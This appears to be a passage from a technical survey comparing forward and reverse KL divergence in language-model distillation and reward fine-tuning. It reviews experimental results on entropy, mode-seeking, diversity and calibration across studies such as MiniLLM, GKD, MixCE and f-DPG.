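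Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and whether the student trained on its own text or the teacher's. Training on the student's own text led to higher entropy, the opposite of what one would expect if on-policy sampling caused the loss of variety. The choice of divergence affected entropy two to three times as much as the choice of text, and the teacher's size hardly mattered. At the final test's sampling temperature, all twelve students solved between 43.00% and 46.27% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test set, compared with 42.87% before training, so these are modest changes to a working model.

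Each combination had only one random seed per teacher. Entropy on a student's own answers can also change when different answers become long, because the average is taken over tokens and long answers count for more. Zucchet and Linderman checked for this by measuring entropy on a fixed set of teacher-written answers, where only the student's weights can change it. The divergence had the same effect there, and the largest drop in entropy came from reverse KL with teacher-written text, which involves no on-policy sampling.

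Zhao and colleagues had already run the same four combinations with two of these teachers, averaging three runs for each. They too found that entropy depends mostly on the divergence and much less on the source of the text. When they trained on responses of up to 4,096 tokens, reverse KL brought entropy close to zero. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Zucchet and Linderman reused most of the earlier settings, including the student and the training problems. Both studies also used a very small model doing maths.

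The drop in entropy can compound when the teacher changes along with the student. In self-distillation, the teacher is the student itself with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution. This information lowers the teacher's entropy, training on the teacher's outputs lowers the student's, and the next teacher then starts from that lower entropy. Zucchet and Linderman fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B Instruct this way on chemistry questions. Entropy stayed stable with λ = 0.5 but collapsed with reverse KL. It also collapsed at λ = 0.5 when the teacher was always the latest version of the student, but not when the teacher followed the student slowly. In longer runs with a smaller model on school maths problems, they tested five settings, and only forward KL ended with higher entropy than it started with. The largest difference was between λ = 0 and λ = 0.25, which fits the abrupt change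 in the toy model, but five settings are too few to confirm it.

### When to expect mode-seeking

The entropy measurements show that reverse KL sharpens language models, but low entropy per token doesn't imply a missing mode. A student can become more certain about wording and punctuation while still choosing evenly between two ways of solving a problem. Determining whether reverse KL removes whole kinds of answer requires looking at complete responses.

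There, the rule from *CoDMD* extends to students that can produce several modes. Suppose the teacher uses mode j for a share w_j of its responses, the student uses it for a share s_j, and the student's version of that mode has a reverse KL of D_j from the teacher's. If the modes don't overlap, the reverse KL over whole responses is

Σ s_j [log(s_j/w_j) + D_j],

and the best shares are proportional to w_j exp(−D_j). For example, a teacher might write half of its solutions in algebra and half in geometry. If the student can copy the algebra perfectly but is off by 0.01 nats per token in geometry, a 300-token solution has D = 3, and the best student uses geometry in only 4.7% of its responses. Under forward KL the best share stays at 50%, however badly the student does geometry. So mode-seeking is to be expected when a student handles some of the teacher's modes worse than others, and more strongly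 for longer responses, provided that training follows the exact sequence-level loss.

Ordinary on-policy distillation usually doesn't make the student mode-seeking in this way. The student chooses between algebra and geometry in its first few tokens, where it can match the teacher's even split, and the shortened gradient doesn't penalize those tokens for the poor geometry that follows. The student can become mode-seeking this way if the trainer restores the missing part of the gradient.

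A student can also end up missing some of the teacher's modes because it rarely produced them at the start. Reverse KL is very slow to restore such modes, so this can happen whether or not the student is able to imitate the teacher closely. A lasting gap is more likely when training is short or when the student has already lost variety in an earlier stage. A student that starts with varied outputs and can imitate its teacher closely should keep the teacher's modes under either forward or reverse KL. If the teacher is far beyond the student's capacity, reverse KL may even leave the student more random than the teacher.

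## Distillation and text-generation experiments that compare the two losses

Several groups have trained language models with both losses and compared the results. The earliest groups used human-written text, which doesn't come with target probabilities, so each had to find a workaround. Since 2023, most comparisons have used distillation, where the teacher model supplies those probabilities.

### Reverse KL without a teacher

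Popov and Kudinov (2018), in *Fine-tuning of Language Models with Discriminator*, estimated the missing probabilities with a second network. They first trained a language model q₀ in the usual way. They then trained a discriminator, which looks at a real context and estimates, for each possible next word, the chance r that the word came from q₀ and not from the real text. A perfect discriminator would output

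r = q₀/(q₀ + p), which gives p = q₀ (1 − r)/r.

For example, if the model gives a word a probability of 0.02 and r is 0.8, the estimated true probability is 0.005. Popov and Kudinov used these estimates to fine-tune the language model on the sum of the cross-entropy and the reverse KL.

On Penn Treebank, a standard test collection, perplexity fell from 52.45 to 52.12, a record at the time. On a much larger collection of web text, a simpler model's perplexity fell from 129.08 to 127.46. In a control run on Penn Treebank, the discriminator always answered 0.5 and so gave no information, and perplexity was 52.38. The estimated target in that control is q₀ itself, so the extra term only penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

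The discriminator therefore seems to have helped, but a lower reverse KL can't explain the improvement. Popov and Kudinov estimated that the reverse KL on held-out text rose from 0.0002 to 0.015 during fine-tuning. Their estimates could also be far off. In an artificial language, they lowered the model's probability for one word to about 10^(−8). The word's true probability was about 10^(−3), but the discriminator's estimate was about 10^(−6).

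Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, found a way to avoid estimating p at all. Their starting point is the loss

−η E_p[log q(y)] − (1 − η) E_q[log p(y)].

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second is the reverse KL without its entropy term, which rewards variety. Zhang and colleagues argue that the cross-entropy keeps the model's distribution broad enough to make the entropy term unnecessary.

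To get rid of the unknown log p(y), they replace it with p(y). The gradient of E_q[p(y)] is Σ p(y) q(y) ∇log q(y), which is also the average of q(y) ∇log q(y) over human-written text. The trainer can compute that from samples alone. Because the probability of a whole text is too small to be a practical weight, they use the probability of each token instead. The final method is ordinary cross-entropy training in which each token has the weight

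η + (1 − η) q(token | prefix).

Tokens to which the model gives low probability thus count for less. But replacing log p with p also removes the severe penalty on impossible text that motivated the method, because for such text log p is minus infinity, while p is only zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested the exact losses in artificial languages where each word depends only on the previous one and p is known. In a language with 20 words and half of all word pairs forbidden, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the true and learned next-word distributions was 0.0007 for forward KL, 0.0005 for a mixture of the two KLs and 0.136 for reverse KL. However, reverse KL gave the forbidden pairs about a twentieth of the probability that forward KL gave them. The two losses have the same minimum when the network can represent the target, and it evidently could represent it closely, so the reverse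 KL runs must have failed to get near their minimum. Possible causes are the enormous log-ratios that forbidden pairs produce and the approximation the researchers used to pass gradients through sampled words.

The MixCE experiments with real text used GPT-2 models of three sizes, fine-tuned on 50,000 texts from each of three sources. For the largest model on Wikipedia text, MixCE worsened perplexity from 18.24 to 23.44 but raised Mauve, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text (1 is best), from 0.75 to 0.95. Human raters preferred the MixCE model's Wikipedia-style texts in 135 comparisons and the ordinary model's in 85, with 95 ties. The results for web text were similar, and the raters were about evenly split on stories.

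These texts came from sampling the models' full distributions. Zhang and colleagues also tried discarding the least likely tokens at each step, with the cutoff tuned for each model. The ordinary Wikipedia model then scored 0.96 and the MixCE model 0.97, so changing the sampling method gave nearly all of the benefit without changing the loss.

The only report of reverse KL in pretraining itself is more discouraging. It comes from Kotha's blog post *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL*. In some early experiments, Kotha and a collaborator minimised the reverse KL by mistake, and the models collapsed rapidly. Compared with ordinary runs, the models had lower reverse KL, higher forward KL, and outputs that looked much more alike. The post gives no measurements and does not explain how the code obtained the target's probabilities, so this is only an anecdote. The collapse is plausible, however,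 because an untrained model gives almost every sensible text a tiny probability, and reverse KL is very slow to raise the probability of text the model rarely samples.

### MiniLLM: reverse KL over whole responses

In *MiniLLM* (2024, first released in 2023), Gu, Dong and colleagues make the best-known case for reverse KL in distillation. They argue that a small student can't express all the ways a large teacher might answer an open-ended question. Forward KL makes the student cover them anyway, so the student puts probability on text the teacher would almost never write. They expected reverse KL to keep the student to answers it can produce well.

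Their loss is the reverse KL over whole responses, and they minimise it by policy gradient. Apart from a constant that averages out, the gradient is

∇KL(q||p) = −E_q[ Σ_t R_t ∇log q(y_t | prefix) ],

where R_t is the sum of log(p/q) over token t and every token after it. This is the full gradient, including the credit for later tokens that most later methods drop. Training with this gradient alone went badly, so Gu and colleagues made three corrections.

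The first technique reduces noise by splitting R_t into the log-ratio of the current token and the sum of the log-ratios for later tokens. Summing over the vocabulary gives the current token's part exactly, so only the later part relies on sampling.

The second change addresses repetition. Small students could get a good score by repeating phrases, because the teacher gives repeated phrases high probabilities. Gu and colleagues therefore sample each token from a mixture of the teacher's distribution (20%) and the student's (80%). They correct for the mixture with a weight, which they approximate using only the current token.

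The third deals with length. A token's average log-ratio is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can't be positive, and each additional token tends to lower the total. The student therefore learned to give empty responses. Gu and colleagues fixed this by averaging the log-ratios of later tokens instead of summing them.

The length problem follows from the rule for how a student divides its responses between modes. Suppose the student's full answers have a reverse KL of 0.05 nats per token from the teacher's, and a typical answer has 200 tokens, for a total of 10 nats. If the teacher gives an empty reply once in 10,000 times, the student with the lowest reverse KL gives an empty reply 69% of the time. The optimiser was therefore probably minimising the loss correctly. This also means that the corrected method no longer follows the exact gradient of the reverse KL over whole responses.

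Gu and colleagues tested the corrections on a GPT-2 student with about 120 million parameters. They measured Rouge-L, which scores the overlap between an answer and a human-written reference. With all three corrections, the student scored 24.6 on the main test set. It scored 23.7 without noise reduction, 20.4 without teacher mixing, and 14.7 without length normalisation. Plain fine-tuning on human answers scored 23.3, so distillation without either teacher mixing or length normalisation did worse than fine-tuning alone. In those two runs, the reverse KL still fell during training, but the student produced short, repetitive or meaningless strings.

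The main experiments used about 12,500 human-written instructions and answers, with teachers and students from three model families. The table gives Rouge-L averaged over five test sets.

| | GPT-2, 120M student | OPT, 1.3B student | LLaMA, 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human answers | 16.6 | 20.9 | 26.6 |
| Forward KL on human answers | 17.7 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuning on teacher's answers | 16.5 | 21.0 | 27.5 |
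| MiniLLM | 21.3 | 24.3 | 29.7 |
| Teacher | 23.5 | 26.4 | 29.4 |

These are large improvements, and human raters also preferred the LLaMA student's answers to those of all three alternatives. But MiniLLM trains mostly on the student's own text, while the alternatives train on fixed text, so the experiment changes both the direction of the loss and the source of the text.

Gu and colleagues offered some further results to support the argument about unlikely text. When the reference answer was at most five tokens long, all the methods scored about the same, and MiniLLM's advantage appeared with longer answers. Gu and colleagues explain that short answers have few modes, so a small student can cover them all. The results also fit another explanation. Longer answers leave more room for a student's early mistakes to cause later ones, and training on the student's own text helps with that under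 any loss. When they measured this effect, the error due to unfamiliar prefixes kept growing with length for the students trained on fixed text, but stopped growing after about 150 tokens for MiniLLM.

Gu and colleagues also report that MiniLLM preserves diversity, since 99.0% of the four-word sequences in its answers were distinct, compared with 99.3% to 99.4% for the teacher and the other distilled students. That measure would not detect a student that gives nearly the same answer whenever it is asked the same question. Gu and colleagues consider variety among answers to the same question unimportant for many applications, where one correct response is enough.

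### GKD: changing one thing at a time

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, separated the choice of training text from the choice of loss. Their method, generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), takes a fraction λ of the training text from the student and the rest from a fixed dataset. At each token, the trainer can use forward KL, reverse KL or a Jensen-Shannon divergence that interpolates between the two. GKD uses the shortened gradient, which Agarwal and colleagues say makes training simpler and more stable than MiniLLM's. The shortened gradient also removes the incentive for empty replies, because stopping early no longer avoids a penalty on later tokens.

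Agarwal and colleagues distilled a T5 teacher with about 3 billion parameters into students with 77, 250 and 800 million. All the models had already had supervised fine-tuning on the task. Distillation on the student's own text gave 2.1 times the improvement of the standard methods in summarising news articles, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in school arithmetic.

These results used forward KL for summaries and arithmetic, and a Jensen-Shannon divergence close to forward KL for translation. On all three tasks, training only on the student's text usually beat training only on fixed text, whatever the divergence, so the benefit of on-policy training does not require reverse KL.

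The best divergence depended on the task. In translation, losses between forward and reverse KL did better than either one, though the differences shrank with a larger student. In arithmetic, forward KL did well when the student trained on its own text, and reverse KL was especially good on the fixed dataset. Reverse KL had its clearest success in instruction tuning, where it did much better than forward KL. The student trained on a broad collection of tasks and was then tested on other subjects. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that reverse KL helps the student focus on the main intent of an instruction, but they did not test this explanation.

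For summaries, the effect of the loss depended on how text was sampled from the student. When the student always chose its most likely token, the choice of divergence hardly mattered. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, losses closer to reverse KL gave better but less varied summaries. Lowering the temperature reduced both the variety and the differences in quality between the losses. Like the tuned cutoff in the MixCE experiments, this suggests that reverse KL helps partly by sharpening the distribution, which a developer can also do by changing a sampling setting.

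### Tests that favour one direction

Unlike *MiniLLM*, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) recommends forward KL over reverse KL. With a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher and a 546-million-parameter student, the student's cross-entropy on text was 2.42 nats with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL, so the reverse KL student had about 32% higher perplexity. Forward KL also takes slightly less compute because the trainer doesn't have to compute the student's entropy.

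However, cross-entropy is the forward KL plus a constant, so if the teacher is a good model of the text, training a student with forward KL optimizes nearly the same quantity that the test measures. In the worked example with two good answers and a bad one, candidate 1 would lose this test by 1.22 nats, although it rarely gives the bad answer. We can't tell from the result which student writes better text, but it is still useful to someone who wants a student with good coverage, for example as a starting point for further training.

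Rouge-L on sampled answers has the opposite bias. It scores only what the student writes, so never giving a second good answer barely lowers the student's score, while any unlikely token it samples can lower it. Training GPT-2 with MixCE made its perplexity worse but its generated text better, which shows that the two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same model.

### Overconfidence in reverse KL students

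Researchers in 2026 mostly took on-policy distillation with reverse KL as the standard method and looked for its weaknesses. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* traces one of them to the gradient. Pick one token m, and let q_m and p_m be its probabilities under the student and the teacher. Then

KL(q||p) = KL between (q_m, 1 − q_m) and (p_m, 1 − p_m) + (1 − q_m) × D,

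where D is the reverse KL over the other tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. The student can reduce the last term by learning the other tokens better, which lowers D. It can also reduce it by raising q_m, which makes the other tokens matter less.

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The student already matches the teacher on the first token, so forward KL doesn't change that token's score. Reverse KL raises it with a strength of q_m(1 − q_m)D, or 0.13, where q_m is the student's probability for the first token and D is the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's relative probabilities for the other two. If the student couldn't correct those relative probabilities, it would minimize reverse KL by giving the first token 72%. A student that can correct them will eventually return to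 60%, so lasting overconfidence requires a student that is too small to match its teacher or a training run that ends early.

Replacing the factor 1 − q_m with a constant removes the incentive to raise q_m. The resulting loss was compared with forward and reverse KL on the same instruction data as *MiniLLM*, using the average Rouge-L over five test sets.

| Teacher and student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Modified reverse KL |
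|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32B to 4B | 25.65 | 27.30 | 27.72 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B to 1B | 22.90 | 26.71 | 27.14 |
| OPT, 6.7B to 1.3B | 20.91 | 21.07 | 23.11 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B to 1B, on-policy | 23.51 | 27.07 | 27.60 |

Reverse KL beat forward KL for every pair, though only barely for OPT. It also made students more confident, raising their average confidence from 0.75 to 0.91, which is higher than the teacher's. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.755 to 0.600, but another measure of variety, based on the overlap between answers, was about the same for both losses. The modification raised the share of distinct word pairs only to 0.622, so its better scores probably come from something other than restored variety.

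Claude Haiku 4.5, used as an automatic judge, also scored the Qwen3 student higher on average with reverse KL (30.0 out of 100) than with forward KL (21.8), and highest with the modified loss (41.5). On one of the three test sets, however, it scored reverse KL slightly below forward KL, whereas Rouge-L scored reverse KL higher.

The researchers think large vocabularies are another reason reverse KL does well. In a toy test with 1,000 tokens, the two losses reached similar solutions by the end of training. With 50,000 tokens, reverse KL converged much faster because it quickly suppressed the long tail of unlikely tokens. Reverse KL has this advantage whenever the student starts with too much probability in the tail.

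### Positions where the teacher is uncertain

Overconfidence could do the most harm where a solution can continue in several good ways. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* examined this in maths, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and three smaller students. On competition problems, 18.5% of the tokens in the teacher's solutions were at positions with an entropy of at least 1 nat, compared with 6.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained by ordinary on-policy distillation. Each model was measured on its own solutions, so differences in the text may explain some of the gap.

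The researchers also use a toy experiment to argue that reverse KL gives unstable signals when the teacher is uncertain. The student has a vocabulary of 80 tokens but samples only from its current top ten. Its most likely token changed about 7 times during training with a confident teacher and 84 times with an uncertain one.

The top-ten rule probably explains much of that. The uncertain teacher typically puts about half of its probability on its ten most likely tokens, but the student must put all of its probability on ten tokens. The student therefore overestimates those tokens on average, and the toy update lowers their scores until other tokens replace them. The exact gradient subtracts the average reward, so it would not lower all ten scores together. The confident teacher puts about 95% of its probability on its top ten, and the problem almost disappears.

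The proposed method uses reverse KL on every token and adds forward KL on the 15% to 20% of tokens where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8 nats. To save memory, it computes the forward KL over only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. The researchers compared several losses on the 1.7-billion-parameter student, always training on the student's own text. They sampled eight solutions per problem and measured the share of correct solutions and the share of problems with at least one correct solution, both averaged over four test sets.

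| | Correct solutions, % | Problems solved at least once, % |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 30.0 | 47.3 |
| Reverse KL | 30.4 | 47.9 |
| Reverse KL plus a bonus for entropy | 30.2 | 49.4 |
| Reverse KL plus forward KL at every token | 30.2 | 51.1 |
| Reverse KL plus forward KL at uncertain tokens | 31.7 | 50.7 |

The two pure losses are nearly equal, and each does better on some of the test sets. Combining them helps more than choosing between them, particularly when the measure is whether the student solves a problem at least once, which rewards variety. The entropy bonus kept the student's entropy as high as the new method did but helped less, so the student seems to benefit from learning which alternatives are likely under the teacher. The advantage of adding forward KL only at uncertain tokens is less clear. The student solved slightly more problems at least once when forward KL was added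 at every token, and two of the four test sets have 30 problems each, so one extra problem moves their scores by 3.3 points.

Across all three student sizes and six test sets, students trained with the method solved 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points more of the problems at least once than students trained with ordinary on-policy distillation. The largest student, which also trained on harder problems, gained the most.

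### Direction of the loss or source of the text

The results of these two studies differ greatly on what matters most. The table compares the separate effects in each study, measured by Rouge-L for the Llama student and by the percentage of correct solutions on MATH500 for the Qwen3 student.

| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions, human-written text | 22.90 | 26.71 |
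| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions, student's own text | 23.51 | 27.07 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, maths, teacher's text | 63.80 | – |
| Qwen3 1.7B, maths, student's own text | 67.20 | 67.76 |

On instruction tasks, changing the KL direction changed the score by more than 3.5 points, while changing the source of the text changed it by about half a point. The source mattered more in maths, where it made a difference of 3.4 points, compared with about half a point for the direction. Some of that 3.4-point difference may have other causes, because the maths run on the teacher's text also used different software and an extra loss term. But runs that mixed student and teacher text also suggest that the source matters. When both runs used forward KL, the score was 64.53 with half the text from the student and 67.20 with all of it from the student.

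Differences in sampling may explain much of the contrast. The instruction study sampled at a temperature of 1. The maths study used the same temperature but sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 80% of the probability. This cutoff removes most of the unlikely text that a student trained with forward KL would otherwise produce, and with it most of the advantage of reverse KL. The tasks also differ, so this is only a hypothesis, but it agrees with the results for MixCE and for GKD's summaries. Tuning the temperature or the cutoff separately for each student before comparing them would test it directly.

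### Whether the loss has to be KL

*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* replaces the reverse KL reward with its sign. The usual reward for a sampled token is log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for the token and q is the student's. The new reward is +1 if the teacher's probability is higher than the student's and −1 if it is lower. For example, if the student gives a token a probability of 0.5, the usual reward is −6.9 when the teacher gives it 0.0005 and −0.02 when the teacher gives it 0.49. The new reward is −1 in both cases.

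The researchers compared the two rewards on five pairs of models for maths and two for code, with the same data and settings for each reward. The scores are averages over several test sets.

| Student | Before training | Reverse KL | +1/−1 reward | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, maths | 41.0 | 54.7 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base, maths | 17.3 | 21.2 | 22.2 | 30.9 |
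| Llama 3.2 3B, maths | 11.3 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, maths | 42.0 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, maths | 48.1 | 54.8 | 55.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, code | 51.5 | 55.4 | 55.2 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, code | 41.6 | 51.0 | 50.6 | 51.9 |

The two rewards never differed by more than a point. Accuracy, entropy and response length also changed in the same way during training. The researchers' explanation is that the student keeps returning to similar situations, so if it overshoots the teacher's probability, the reward changes sign and pushes it back.

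The new reward does still minimise a divergence, however. For a fixed prefix, the average update is

E_q[ sign(p − q) ∇log q ] = Σ sign(p − q) ∇q = −∇ Σ |p − q|,

and Σ|p − q| is twice the total variation distance between the student's and the teacher's next-token distributions. So the experiment compares reverse KL with a symmetric distance and finds little difference. It shows that on-policy distillation doesn't depend on the particular form of the KL divergence, but the student is still learning to match the teacher's distribution.

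Another experiment comes closer to doing without a divergence. For the Qwen3 4B maths student, the researchers gave a reward of +1 only to tokens whose probability under the teacher was at least 2.2 times their probability under the student. Fewer than 1.5% of tokens received a reward, yet the student scored 64.5. Training failed when the researchers reversed the direction of the updates on tokens where the two probabilities differed strongly. The teacher is a version of the student after reinforcement learning, and their probabilities are within a factor of 2.2 of each other on more than 90% of tokens. With a less closely related teacher, rewarding so few tokens might not be enough.

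### Sorting the failures

Reduced uncertainty is the failure most clearly caused by the direction of the KL loss. Models become more confident when researchers switch from forward to reverse KL and change nothing else, which agrees with most of Zucchet and Linderman's entropy measurements. This failure is harder to fix after training than the excess probability that forward KL gives to poor text. A lower temperature or a cutoff suppresses unlikely tokens, but no sampling setting can reliably bring back an answer that the student has almost stopped giving.

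Empty replies, by contrast, occur when the trainer combines reverse KL with the full gradient over long responses, because stopping early lets the student avoid later penalties. Either length normalisation or the shortened gradient removes the problem. Someone who sees a student's answers shrinking during training should therefore check how the code assigns credit to later tokens before changing the direction of the loss.

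The repetitive text in the *MiniLLM* experiments is a problem with the teacher's scores. A teacher's probabilities are a reasonable guide on text like its own, but a weak student may write something the teacher would never have written, and the teacher may then assign high probability to repeating it. Forward KL on the student's text would rely on the same scores. Mixing some of the teacher's tokens into the samples helped because it kept them close to text on which the teacher's probabilities were useful.

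A poor match between teacher and student can also limit how much the student learns without visible collapse. With reverse KL, the Qwen3 4B maths student closed 92% of the gap to its teacher, while the 1.7B student closed 29% and the 30B student 30%. The +1/−1 reward gave similar figures of 96%, 36% and 32%. These pairs differ in more than how well the models match, but the choice of pair mattered far more than the choice between the two losses. Some developers already choose the KL direction according to the teacher. *PACED* (2026) uses forward KL with a stronger teacher and reverse KL when a model teaches itself, but this was a design decision, not the result of a comparison.

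## Reward fine-tuning experiments: diversity, forgetting and calibration

Language models often give less varied answers after reward fine-tuning. The common explanation is that this training minimises a reverse KL, which is mode-seeking. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives this explanation as its reason for trying other divergences, and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on it.

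Reward fine-tuning does reduce the variety of a model's answers. Kruszewski and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They trained it with GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and rewards each one for beating the group's average. On 200 new problems, the share of correct proofs rose from 55.3% to 70.0%. But when each model had 256 attempts per problem, the original model solved 173 problems at least once and the trained model only 162. For one problem, the trained model wrote the same proof 16 times out of 16.

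However, that GRPO run had no KL penalty and only maximised the reward, so blaming the direction of the KL divergence requires further argument.

### Changing the divergence

Go and colleagues varied the divergence used to compare the model with its target, while keeping the target fixed. Their method, f-DPG, always trains on the model's own samples, so the source of the text stays the same too. Each sampled text gets a reward that depends only on t, its probability under the target divided by its probability under the model. The table shows this reward, relative to the reward for a text with t = 1, for a text the model produces far too often and for one it produces far too rarely.

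| | t = 0.001 (far too common) | t = 1,000 (far too rare) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −1.0 | +999 |
| Reverse KL | −6.9 | +6.9 |
| Jensen-Shannon | −0.7 | +6.2 |
| Total variation | −0.5 | +0.5 |

In one task, a small GPT-2 model had to write texts with positive sentiment. The reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that the text was positive, and β was 0.1, so the target distribution weighted each text's original probability by the classifier's probability raised to the tenth power. Reverse KL produced the most positive texts and the lowest entropy. It did not lower any of the other three divergences from the target, which suggests that the model covered only part of the target distribution. Each of the other losses lowered all four divergences.

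Results on other tasks were less clear. When every text had to contain a particular word, reverse KL again tended to lower entropy, but Go and colleagues found no significant difference in the variety of the sentences. Forward KL did worst on these tasks, even when success was measured by forward KL. The word "amazing" appears in about one text in 1,000 from the original model, so early in forward KL training, a sample that contains it has a weight of about 1,000 and the others have a weight of zero. Jensen-Shannon divergence was a good compromise between meeting the goal and keeping variety. On the sentiment task, the ranking of the losses stayed much the same for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

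Go and colleagues also tested a target that the model could represent exactly, because the target was another model with the same architecture. Under reverse KL, entropy fell sharply at first and then recovered as the model covered the rest of the target. This is what the toy models predict when the model has enough capacity and training lasts long enough.

Wang and colleagues changed the KL penalty instead, which also changes the target. They extended DPO to other penalties by changing how it computes the reward from the model's probabilities. With a forward KL penalty, that reward is −β q₀/q rather than the usual β log(q/q₀). They then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers.

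| Penalty | Accuracy on preferences, % | Entropy | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| Halfway between the two KLs | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.210 |

The forward KL model had the most variety, but it predicted which of two answers people prefer barely better than chance. A model that learns little from its training also keeps most of its original variety. The forward KL model might learn little because, in the formula, the inferred reward starts at −β and can't rise above zero, so making a preferred answer more likely can add at most β to its reward. The halfway penalty looks like a better compromise, because it kept nearly all the variety of forward KL and was seven points more accurate.

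### From forward to reverse KL in theorem proving

Kruszewski and colleagues applied f-DPG to the Lean problems. Their target is the original model's distribution with incorrect proofs removed, which is the limit of the tilted distribution as β approaches zero. Of the distributions that produce only correct proofs, this one has the smallest reverse KL from the original model.

They used a family of losses with a parameter α, where α = 0 gives forward KL and α = 1 gives reverse KL. (Wang and colleagues use the opposite convention for α.) Apart from constants and a cap on large values, the reward for a proof is t^(1−α).

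| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect proof | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct proof with the right probability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct proof that is ten times too rare | 10 | 3.2 | 1.002 |

When α is low, the model earns a large reward for a correct proof it has almost stopped writing. At α = 0.999, it earns practically the same reward for every correct proof, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers trained each model for 200 steps on 512 proofs per step.

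| | Correct proofs, % | Problems solved at least once, out of 200 | Entropy of the lemmas used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.3 | 173 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0 | 162 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 174 | 3.94 |
| α = 0 | 61.8 | 176 | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 177 | 3.87 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 172 | 3.47 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 163 | 2.54 |

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the target is sound and that the loss of variety comes from approximating it with a mode-seeking divergence. The trend across α is clear enough, although the results are noisy. For example, the number of problems solved drops from 172 to 163 between α = 0.96 and α = 0.97.

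The results near α = 1 are less clearly an effect of reverse KL, though. The target excludes incorrect proofs entirely, so the reverse KL from it is infinite, as with the ban on curse words. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the loss splits into two parts. The first measures how often the model is wrong and grows without limit as α approaches 1, while the second measures how the model divides its probability among correct proofs and stays finite. Close to α = 1, the first part is so much larger that the loss barely reflects the variety of the model's correct proofs.

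GRPO with a penalty was the only run with a finite reverse KL to minimise, and it kept all of its coverage. That isn't conclusive either, because training had not changed the model much. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct proof by e^10, or about 22,000, so the model should solve even a problem that the original model solves 1% of the time more than 99% of the time. The run reached only 60.7%. It would help to know how many problems plain GRPO can solve when its accuracy passes 62% during training. If it still solves about 175, much of the apparent effect of α comes from how far each run has moved from the original model.

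### When the target has only one answer

GX-Chen and colleagues think the trouble starts with the target. For any two answers, the tilted distribution p satisfies

log[p(y₁)/p(y₂)] = log[q₀(y₁)/q₀(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

If the rewards are equal, the last term disappears, and the two answers keep their reference proportions whatever β is, as B and C did in the earlier three-answer example. Lowering β therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

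If the rewards differ, a small β magnifies the difference. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring output by e^100, or about 10^43. A reward model could easily score two equally good poems 0.1 apart, and the perfectly trained model would then only ever write the higher-scoring one.

When the rarer of two answers has the higher reward, β determines which one the trained model favors. In one simulation, the common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the rare one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. According to the formula, the two answers should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained model did switch from the common answer to the rare one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

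Replacing the penalty with a forward KL doesn't remove the problem. The optimum then becomes

p(y) = β q₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19, so B is still three times as likely as C.

Nor does a forward KL penalty turn the training into forward KL minimisation. The gradient of the penalised reward is

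Σ [q(y) r(y) + β q₀(y)] ∇log q(y).

Minimizing the forward KL from a fixed target h moves the model along Σ h(y) ∇log q(y). No fixed h can match q(y) r(y), because q(y) r(y) changes as the model changes. The usual argument for a forward KL penalty, that forward KL covers every mode, therefore doesn't apply here.

Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards so that the target becomes even. The trainer sets a threshold for a good answer and picks an anchor z, the good answer in the batch that is most likely under the reference model. Every good answer y then gets the reward

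r(z) + β [log q₀(z) − log q₀(y)].

Rarer answers receive a bonus that exactly cancels their lower starting probability. In the three-answer example, B is the anchor and C's reward rises from 1 to 1.55. The target becomes 0.12 for A and 0.44 for each of the good answers, B and C.

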